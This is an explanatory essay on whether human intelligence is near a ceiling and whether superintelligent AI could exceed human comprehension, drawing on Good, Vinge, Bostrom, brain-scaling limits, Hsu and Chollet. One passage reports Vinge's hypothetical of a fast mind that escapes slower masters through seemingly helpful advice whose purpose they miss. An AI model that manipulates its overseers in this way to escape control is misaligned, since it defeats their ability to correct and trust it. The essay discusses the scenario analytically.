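# Does human intelligence have a ceiling, and could AI exceed it in ways people cannot comprehend?

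## What would it mean for intelligence to have a ceiling, or for a mind to be beyond comprehension?

Human intelligence is the set of abilities with which people learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Whether those abilities are near a maximum is an open question. Some people think the human mind is already about as good as a mind can usefully get. Others think that minds far above the human level are possible, and that people may build them as artificial intelligence (AI). People also disagree about whether such minds would know things that no human could ever understand, or only things that humans could learn too, given good explanations and enough time.

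Here, intelligence means the ability to reach goals, and to learn how to reach them, across many different settings. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues that a concept of intelligence fit for machines has to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike, without favouring any particular senses, goals or hardware. An IQ score can't do this because it compares a person with a group whose average is 100. It also doesn't show how far ability could go. A single skill is a poor measure too. Some intelligence tests include mental arithmetic, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it isn't highly intelligent by this definition because it can do nothing else.

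A ceiling is a level of ability that a mind cannot pass. One person with no tools has a much lower ceiling than humanity with all of its tools. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) guessed that someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. An essay in The Conversation points out that humans are biologically the same as they were 40,000 years ago, when nobody knew of bacteria or black holes. So even if a single brain has a hard limit, we could infer little from it about how far humanity could get, and even less about other kinds of minds.

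### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about "the limits of intelligence" often conflate three questions. Could individual humans be much smarter than they are? Could any possible mind, whatever its makeup, be much smarter than humans? Could humans understand what such a mind knows? Answering one of these doesn't settle the others.

Suppose that individual humans could not be any smarter, because a brain has to fit inside a skull. A computer doesn't. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists this among the advantages of digital minds: they can use many more components than a head has room for. Humans could then sit right at their own ceiling with a great deal of space above it. (Bostrom himself doubts that humans are at even the biological ceiling. He sees no reason to think that *Homo sapiens* is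 the best that biology could do, in a passage that appears on organism.earth's page of quotations from Bostrom.)

Even if much smarter minds are possible, their knowledge might still be easy for people to follow. For example, a person working by hand has no hope of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number. But once a machine has found them, anyone patient enough can check the answer by multiplying them.

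Conversely, even if no possible mind could be much smarter than a human, there would still be things that no person fully understands. According to the essay in The Conversation, scientists build computer models of the climate because none of them could picture all its interlocking processes at once. A climate model isn't smarter than the people who wrote it, but no single person among them can follow everything it does.

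### Four things that "comprehend" can mean

Much of the disagreement about incomprehensible minds depends on what "comprehend" means, and the word covers at least four different achievements. A long multiplication is enough to show the differences. Suppose a calculator multiplies 4,729 by 8,317 and displays 39,331,093.

*Using* the result means acting on it. A builder who trusts the calculator can copy its number into an order for bricks without knowing anything about multiplication.

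*Checking* means confirming that the result is right. The builder could redo the whole multiplication on paper, but casting out nines is much quicker. The builder adds up the digits of each number, and keeps adding until one digit remains. 4,729 gives 22 and then 4; 8,317 gives 19, then 10, then 1; the calculator's answer gives 31 and then 4. Since 4 times 1 is 4, the answer passes. The test isn't conclusive, because a wrong answer picked at random would pass about one time in nine, and the right answer with two digits swapped would always pass. A person can run the test without knowing why it works.

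*Explaining* means saying why the result holds. Because 8,317 is 8,000 plus 300 plus 10 plus 7, the problem splits into four easier multiplications, and their results (37,832,000, 1,418,700, 47,290 and 33,103) add up to the number on the display.

*Intuiting* means having a feel for the result. 4,729 is a bit under 5,000 and 8,317 is a bit over 8,000, so their product should be near 40 million. Someone with good number sense would reject 3.9 million at a glance. But hardly anyone, even among people who can explain every step of the calculation, has a feel for why the answer should end in 093.

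None of this is worrying with a calculator, because a schoolchild with a pencil can supply whatever is missing. The worrying cases are those where no amount of pencil work would be enough. Here too, people often don't say which sense of the word they mean. Some philosophers think that certain problems will defeat humans forever. Colin McGinn uses the term cognitive closure for a mind whose makeup prevents it from ever grasping a given truth. The essay in The Conversation argues that these philosophers often conflate the prediction that humans will never find the true theory of something with the prediction that humans may well find it but never make sense of it. It illustrates the second prediction with the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which announces that the answer to the ultimate question is 42. Quantum mechanics is a milder, real example. Physicists use the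 theory and have tested its predictions to great accuracy, yet the physicist Richard Feynman remarked that nobody understands it.

The claim that a mind is "beyond human comprehension" can therefore be weak or strong. It may mean only that humans would lack a feel for some of what a smarter mind knows, which is hardly controversial, since they already lack a feel for the last digits of a multiplication. The claim that humans could not even check that mind's results, with all their instruments and computers, is much stronger and needs its own argument.

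### Where the debate came from

The idea that machines might leave human thought behind is much older than today's AI systems. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 predicting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Later writers usually start from the statistician I. J. Good's version, which Chalmers calls the basic argument in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

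The argument depends on whether there is a ceiling for any possible mind and, if so, how high it is. The chain of improvements continues only while a more intelligent machine is possible and building it doesn't take too many resources. If the ceiling were only slightly above the best humans, Good's definition would describe a machine that nobody could build.

Good said less about comprehension. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. Of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In a passage Vinge quotes, he also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make,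 provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would also have to be able to use what the machine told them, and preferably to check it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which didn't happen.

Vinge's 1993 paper for a NASA symposium moved the emphasis from the intelligence explosion to what people could know about it in advance. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He supported this mainly by analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection does, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower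 animals. Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had already met "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations ended in something they could not know. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

This is mostly a claim about prediction, which is different from comprehension. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but cannot forecast far ahead because, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains, any small imprecision in the first measurements grows over time. A weak chess player who could never have predicted a master's move may see the point of it once it is on the board. So Vinge's analogy, if it holds, shows that people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do, but not whether people could make sense of it afterwards, perhaps with those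 minds' help. Vinge also made some predictions about superhuman minds later in the same paper, such as that they would communicate at far higher rates than speech allows and copy or merge parts of themselves.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate most of its current vocabulary. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, describes the third form as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively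 much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, roughly as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Speed alone does not create truths that humans cannot understand. Bostrom describes an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That figure is about right, since five hours at that speed equal 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years. Examiners could read the thesis, because a human mind took every step in it and another human mind could take the same steps more slowly.

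Vinge made a related point about minds that are merely fast, which he called "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The computer scientist Wilks (2019) went further. He objected that it is hard to connect speed with any gain in a program's intelligence, since running more processors in parallel can always provide more speed, and what matters is how well the system stores and retrieves what it knows. That seems too strong if intelligence is the ability to reach goals, because many goals have deadlines and a mind that finds the right move sooner will reach more of them. But Wilks and Vinge are both right that speed doesn't obviously change what kind of thought a mind can have.

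In practice, great speed could still produce more research than people could understand. In one calendar year, the emulation would do 10,000 years of research. If reading research is a hundred times faster than doing it, which is a generous guess, one person would need a century to read that year's output. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in a year, but if the late results build on the early ones, none of them would have followed the argument from beginning to end. By then the emulation would be another 10,000 years ahead. It could write summaries, but readers would have to trust them or find a way to test them, so at least part of the difficulty would shift from explaining the research to checking it.

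In Vinge's own example of the danger, the minds differ only in speed. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to an escape. At that ratio, one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. The masters might understand every sentence of the advice without recognizing its purpose.

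A collective superintelligence raises much the same practical problem. If its members are about as capable as humans, a human could in principle follow each member's contribution, but nobody may be able to understand the whole. Large scientific projects such as the climate models already have this problem.

Only the quality form clearly raises the possibility that a human with unlimited time would still fail to understand. Its definition doesn't settle the question, because it describes tasks that humans cannot *do*, and plenty of people can follow a symphony or a proof that they could never have produced. With enough paper and enough years, a person could carry out by hand every step of any program a computer can run, including a superintelligent one, so one could object that the quality form is only a matter of speed. But that person might get the right output without ever being able to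 say what it meant, just as someone can cast out nines without knowing why the method works.

The three forms may not stay separate for long. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that they differ in what each can do directly, but that any one of them could eventually produce the others. A mind that was only fast could use its extra millennia to design a better kind of mind.

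## Why are humans not smarter, and are we near a local maximum?

*Messing with the mind* reports that the human braincase roughly tripled in size over the last three million years, from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres. It notes that bodies also grew over this period, so the larger brain was partly just what a larger body needed. If bigger brains helped our ancestors so much, why didn't they keep growing to three litres? One possible answer is that natural selection reached a point where any further increase would have done more harm than good.

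Biologists picture evolution as movement across a fitness landscape. Each point is a possible design for an animal, neighbouring points differ by a small mutation, and a point's height is the number of surviving offspring that the design tends to leave. Natural selection moves a population uphill, because variants that leave more offspring become more common, and the population stops at the top of the hill it is on. That hilltop is a local maximum, where every small change makes the design worse, though a very different design on another hill may be much better.

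Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the human appendix as a likely example of a local maximum. It becomes infected easily, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection could kill, so people would probably have been better off without one. But small appendices become infected more often than large ones. A lineage that lost its appendix gradually would have to pass through generations with dangerously small ones, so natural selection may have preserved the organ.

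### What a bigger or faster brain would cost

Brains use a lot of energy. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, the human brain is 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the calories burned at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that a gorilla, which has 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion, has to eat for about eight hours a day to meet its brain's energy needs. Cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food, may have given humans enough energy to support more neurons.

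Feeding extra brain tissue was a serious burden for a hunter-gatherer, but it is a much smaller one today. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the brain's power at about 15 watts, which comes to some 310 kilocalories a day. Doubling that would take about one extra sandwich a day. Hofman thinks blood vessels could evolve to deliver the fuel and carry away the heat. He cites a model by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick in which heat and metabolism alone don't limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

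A more familiar obstacle to larger brains is that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis would make walking on two legs less efficient. But more of the brain's growth can happen after birth, and Hofman doubts that birth limits adult brain size. Slower growth also makes a child depend on its parents for longer, which was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now.

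The constraints inside the brain are harder to get around. If each of U units had its own connection to every other unit, there would be U(U − 1) connections, so ten units would need 90 and a hundred would need 9,900. Real brains use fewer connections. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which still lets a signal pass between any two modules in about two steps. Even so, bigger brains devote a larger share of their volume to wiring. White matter, the tissue made of long-range fibres, makes up 9 percent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 percent in humans. Hofman's curve predicts that it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human size.

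Longer fibres also mean longer delays. A neuron sends its pulses along a fibre called an axon. Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40 percent. Doubling the speed would take an axon about four times as wide, with four times the energy use and sixteen times the cross-section. If the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain thickened enough to keep pace with a growing brain, it would push the halves apart and cancel any gain. Fatty insulation, called myelin, makes axons faster and lets them use less energy, and larger brains have more of it, but insulated axons are bulky.

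Making axons thinner instead would make their signals less reliable. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat alone can open or shut. A neuron normally has so many valves that the few that misfire have little effect, but a thinner axon has room for fewer of them. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single valve that opens by accident can then set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer valves would misfire less, but opening them would take more energy.

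Two models that try to combine such constraints place the human brain not far below its peak. In Hofman's model, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times today's. Modern humans have about two-thirds of that maximum capacity. In the model by Cochrane and colleagues, the human brain is 20 to 30 percent below the optimum, which it would reach at about twice its present volume. I would not rely heavily on either estimate.

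Hofman fitted his curve to living primates, and it peaks at a brain size about two and a half times the largest in his data. Theеquantity that peaks in his model is the volume of the regions beneath the cortex, which is at best an indirect measure of thinking power. Laughlin doubts that there is any hard limit on brain function and expects diminishing returns instead.

Scaling rules of this kind have also failed before. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, but the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that most primate neurons hardly grow. Humans fit 100 billion neurons, by the article's figure, into a brain of 1.4 kilograms. Under the rodent rule, a brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms, so someone who knew only rodents might have concluded that no walking animal could have so many.

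Similarities between the brains of distantly related animals are weak evidence for a ceiling on intelligence. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth reports that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. That may mean the arrangement is about as good as neurons allow. The evidence is weak because bees and humans share this arrangement but differ enormously in what they can work out.

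### Why more focus or memory is not always better

Even if more of a mental ability required no extra energy or space, it could make a person worse at reaching goals. For example, too much persistence can reduce how much a berry picker gathers. Suppose each bush holds 100 berries, a picker gathers 100(1 − e^(−0.6t)) of them in t minutes, and the walk to the next bush takes five minutes. A picker who leaves each bush after one minute averages 7.5 berries a minute, including the walks. Leaving after three minutes gives 10.4, which is close to the best possible, and leaving after six gives only 8.8. Many mental tasks involve the same tradeoff between continuing and moving on, such as deciding when to abandon an approach to a problem or when to stop gathering information.

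Drugs that increase focus show a similar pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues (2009) gave people amphetamines before a word-association task, and the drug helped those who started with low scores and hurt those who started with high ones.

Improving one ability can also harm another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who complained that he was bad at remembering faces. He noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different to him. People with a large working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once, are more likely to miss their own name when someone says it in a conversation they are ignoring.

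These findings explain why simple ways of boosting the mind tend to disappoint, but they don't show that the average person is as smart as a human can be. Some people are far more able than average without any obvious penalty. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by DragonGod cites the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that such ability is possible without crippling social defects.

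### The least intelligent species that could build a civilisation

Bostrom doubts that humans are at the biological ceiling. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says they filled that niche because they got there first.

Suppose that starting a civilisation takes some minimum level of intelligence, and that our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly towards it. Culture changes much faster than genes do, so the first species to cross the threshold will have cities and universities before it evolves much further. The braincase figures are consistent with this. A rise of 900 millilitres in three million years averages 3 millilitres every 10,000 years, which is roughly the time since the first farms. A species that has only just begun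 to wonder how intelligent it is will therefore probably be close to the minimum. The commenter in DragonGod's discussion compares humans with the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach, which was a poor guide to how well animals could live on land.

People with the same biology as ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so something other than brains, perhaps the climate or the size of populations, may have delayed civilisation. But at a rate of 3 millilitres per 10,000 years, brains would have grown by only 9 millilitres during a delay of 30,000 years.

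A more serious problem with Bostrom's argument is that humans could be both the least intelligent species able to build a civilisation and nearly the most intelligent species that neurons allow. He argues that nothing smarter has evolved because there has been no time for that to happen. This removes one reason for believing in a nearby ceiling, but it doesn't show how much further intelligence could increase.

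*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's opposing guess that intelligence may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio suggests this could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Roth says that these animals have large, widely spaced neurons and slow signals. This is a more ordinary explanation, so their failure to outthink us is weak evidence for such a wall.

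### When people could improve on evolution

Bostrom has also argued, in an answer on Edge, that human brain power is not a constant like the speed of light. But the brain is the product of long trial and error, and people who tinker with it should expect to make it worse. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for finding the exceptions, which is to ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. Anyone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback.

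Conditions have changed since human brains evolved, which may explain why evolution did not make us smarter. Food is now plentiful and caesarean sections are available, so the benefits of a slightly larger brain, or a slightly longer period of growth in infancy, might outweigh the drawbacks today even if they did not on the savannah. The gain from size alone would probably be modest. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so differences in size account for only about a ninth of the variation in ability between people. Changed conditions are a weaker argument for stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

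Another good answer is that people want something evolution never favoured. Contraception is the clearest example, since people use it to have fewer children.

Evolution may instead have been unable to make the change, or too slow. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that any animal could have evolved high-performance silicon chips to assist its neurons, however useful they might have been. They calculate that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

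### A person with every favourable gene

Because selection is slow and imperfect, people still differ in many genes that affect intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) and in Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* that combining the favourable versions of these genes in one person would produce abilities far beyond any in human history.

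Simplifying assumptions make it easy to calculate how far the best possible genome is above average. Suppose that N genes affect intelligence, that each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, that both versions are equally common, and that every helpful copy adds the same amount regardless of the others. Each person carries two copies of each gene, so a genome is like 2N tosses of a fair coin. The average person has N helpful copies, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is √(N/2) copies. The best possible genome has 2N helpful copies, which is N more than average, or N/√(N/2) = √(2N) standard deviations.

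For N = 10,000, the average person has 10,000 helpful copies, with a standard deviation of about 71, and the best genome has 20,000. That is about 141 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2,100 IQ points at 15 points per standard deviation. Hsu estimates more roughly that the best genome is about 100 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to more than 1,000 IQ points, but he writes in Nautilus that it is not clear IQ scores mean anything in that range.

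By comparison, the most gifted of eight billion people should be a little over six standard deviations above the mean. In this model, such a person has about 450 more helpful copies than average, so 52 percent of their copies are helpful instead of 50. Everyone who has ever lived has fallen within a tiny part of the range the model allows.

The main reason to distrust the model is that the research behind it compares only people within a few standard deviations of the mean. Hsu's paper cites this research, which finds that genetic variation in complex traits is mainly additive, meaning that the effects of different genes add up. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range, so the effects may not add up in the same way far outside it.

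Height, like intelligence, depends on thousands of genes, and its standard deviation among men is about 7 centimetres. A man 100 standard deviations taller than average would be nearly nine metres tall. At five times the normal height, he would weigh 125 times as much, but his bones would have only 25 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry five times the usual load. His skeleton would fail long before he had all the genetic variants that increase height. A brain would similarly run into the limits on wiring, signal speed and noise.

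The biologist PZ Myers attacks Hsu's proposal in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). His strongest point, according to Slate Star Codex, is that ten thousand genes would be about half of all human genes, and many of them presumably affect other parts of the body. Choosing the version of each gene that is best for intelligence might leave a person with a failing heart or immune system. Hsu's estimate also depends on how common the helpful versions are assumed to be. If they were already at a frequency of 90 percent, the same calculation would give 47 standard deviations instead of 141.

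In *Another species, an evolution beyond man* (2013), Hsu's best evidence that the effects keep adding up is that breeders have shifted the average of a trait in corn by 30 standard deviations. So the effects can stay additive, or close enough to it, well outside the original range. But breeders work over many generations and discard the plants that fail, and a corn plant can get worse in many other ways and still be useful to a farmer. The figure of 141 is not a forecast of what anyone could build, but even a tenth of that gain would put someone more than twice as far above average as the smartest people alive. That makes it hard to believe that they are at the biological maximum.

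### Is the brain close to the physical limits of efficiency?

People also disagree about how close the brain's energy efficiency is to the physical limit. Laughlin's result suggests that the brain uses energy efficiently, because cortical axons are close to the smallest size at which ion channels work. But that limit applies only to systems that compute with ion channels, and thermodynamics allows computation with far less energy.

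The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Hofman reports that the cortex can support an average of at most about seven pulses per second in each axon. Dividing 15 watts among 86 billion neurons at that rate gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per pulse, or about eight billion times Landauer's minimum. But each pulse delivers a signal to thousands of other cells, so the energy per delivery is closer to a million times the minimum.

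Landauer's figure leaves out the energy every real computer needs to move signals from place to place and make them reliable at a useful speed, so the brain may be closer to the limit than the figure suggests. But how much energy this takes depends on the material, and a metal wire or a glass fibre doesn't have to pump ions across a membrane.

This dispute matters less to the question of a ceiling than it might seem to. Even if no machine could ever think more efficiently than a brain, a machine could still achieve superhuman thought by using much more power. No skull or food supply restricts a computer to 15 watts, and one megawatt would run about 67,000 brains.

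### Why a local maximum is not a ceiling

Even if humans are at a local maximum, where every small change to the brain would leave people worse off, that maximum is specific to evolution, which differs from engineering in what it selected for, what materials it used and how it searched. The AI researcher François Chollet's claim that intelligence itself has an optimum would therefore need separate support.

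Natural selection favored intelligence only as far as it led to more surviving offspring, and being able to prove theorems probably didn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might make people much better at formal mathematics, because there has been little selection for it. AI developers can reward mathematical ability directly, but they still face some of the same problem because they can train a system only on what they can measure, and they have to care about what customers will pay for.

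Evolution also had to build with neurons. The limits set by the birth canal, ion channels and the need to find food don't apply to machines, but geometry still limits them. A computer with U fully connected parts needs U(U − 1) connections, just as a brain does, and signals take time to cross it. Electronic parts also become noisy as they shrink. The Scientific American article warned that in transistors of about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom would cause unpredictable behaviour. But it added that engineers can start again with a different technology, while evolution has to keep modifying parts that are half a billion years old.

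The last difference is that evolution moves by small steps, each of which has to do more good than harm when it appears. Engineers can plan a change that makes a system worse for years before it makes it better, or abandon a design and start again. Current AI developers have only part of this advantage. Training a neural network also consists of many small adjustments, each of which tends to improve the score slightly, so a single training run can get stuck in much the same way. Between runs, though, the developers can change the architecture, the data or the goal.

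The berry picker's problem also applies to machines, because any system with limited time has to decide when to give up on one line of thought and try another. A machine can reduce the problem by running several copies of itself, each pursuing a different line of thought.

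## Is there an upper limit for any mind, and has AI stopped at the human level?

A machine's size isn't limited by a skull, but some limits apply to every mind. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. A ten-year-old can work this out, and a superintelligence that knew nothing more about the coins couldn't do better.

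If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and one head in 18 percent. A player who notices the bias and guesses two heads will win more than four times as often as one who keeps guessing one head, but nobody can win more than 81 percent of rounds in the long run.

Many tasks have a ceiling like this, so the more important question is how far below it people are. People can easily reach the ceiling in the coin game, but machines already play chess well above the human level.

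### A scale with a top

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence extends this idea to all tasks at once. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as the coin game, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect from that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the prizes in an endless coin game would have to shrink from round to round. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit program. E contains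 every such environment that a program can produce. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest because including them would make the test impossible for any computer to run, and because most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn.

No agent can score above 1, since the weights add up to at most 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest score any agent can achieve. At each step, it considers every program that could have produced its history so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. The formula uses the same weights, so AIXI scores highest by construction.

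Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that produces an environment requires knowing which candidate programs would ever finish running, and no program can work that out in every case. The measure has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

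So on this scale there is a ceiling for any possible mind, and everything that people can build lies below it. But the scale doesn't show how far below the ceiling humans are, or how much the gap matters, because nearly all the weight belongs to very simple environments. An agent could score extremely close to the maximum and still be useless in the real world. Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere, except that only one can cure diseases in a world whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. That agent's score is higher by at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301).

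People also dispute the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Other weights would still give a highest possible score, but a different agent might achieve it.

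### Chollet's rounder ball

Chollet thinks that the ceiling is close to the human level. His argument depends on a different definition of intelligence, which he proposed in 2019. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula is roughly

skill × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Of two players who start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. A program that plays superbly after millions of practice games has a lot of skill, but that alone doesn't make it intelligent in Chollet's sense.

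A ratio like this can have a best possible value, because no learner can get more information from an observation than it contains. Suppose a player has to identify a whole number from 1 to 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine answers can distinguish only 512 cases, so no player, however clever, can be sure of succeeding with nine. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024, so a player who halves the range each time needs at most ten questions, which is the best any strategy can guarantee.

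Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet applies this idea to intelligence in general. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since a ball that is already nearly spherical can get only marginally rounder. He rejects the view that intelligence, like height, can increase forever. According to Towell, Chollet believes that humans are already close to the optimum.

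Chollet concedes that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall. He doesn't count these as intelligence, and he says people can get most of them from external tools. The concession is large, because a machine that needs fifteen questions to find the number, but asks them all in a millisecond, will beat the perfect human player in any timed contest. In Bostrom's terms, Chollet's argument is mainly against quality superintelligence. It does little to rule out systems that are merely much faster or much more numerous than people.

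The evidence that humans are near the optimum is also weak. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, argues that Chollet's formal definition is unconvincing and that he proves no theorems about it. His full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate exactly how far a person is from the best possible score.

Towell cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well people and machines generalize from a few examples. Humans score about 85 percent, and Towell reports that AI systems scored well below that. AI has since closed this gap on the original version of the test, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5 percent according to the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page on the model. The score doesn't refute Chollet, because his ratio divides by experience and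 these models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But people can no longer cite machines' failure on these puzzles as evidence that humans are near a ceiling.

In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound. He also listed tasks that people do badly, including four-dimensional navigation and packing puzzles, which they can barely do at all. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest town.

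An even more extreme case is factoring a 200-digit number, which is hopeless by hand. A perfect converter of information into answers could find the two primes from the number alone. Chollet could reply that people only lack the speed. But if that reply covers every problem people are too slow to solve, we can infer little about what a better machine could do from the claim that human intelligence is near-optimal.

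### No free lunch, and other arguments from 2017

Chollet had already argued against runaway AI in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

One of Chollet's arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Coin flips illustrate why the theorem holds. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next flip after a thousand heads is still as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of prediction can beat guessing.

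Yudkowsky replied that we live in a different kind of world, where patterns tend to continue and some methods can learn many more patterns than others. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule sets the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it predicts heads with probability 5/6. It assumes nothing about which way a coin is biased, yet within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. But it can't learn the order of flips. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly.

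Solomonoff induction ranks above the person. It is an ideal method that, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. It can learn any pattern that a short program can generate, though running it would take impossible amounts of computation. So the theorem is compatible with minds far more general than ours, but it doesn't show that one exists, since Solomonoff induction is no easier to build than AIXI.

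Chollet also argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered that people can solve a much broader range of problems than an octopus can, which is why they have walked on the Moon. Chollet observed that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world, and Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what other kinds could do. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no primate could.

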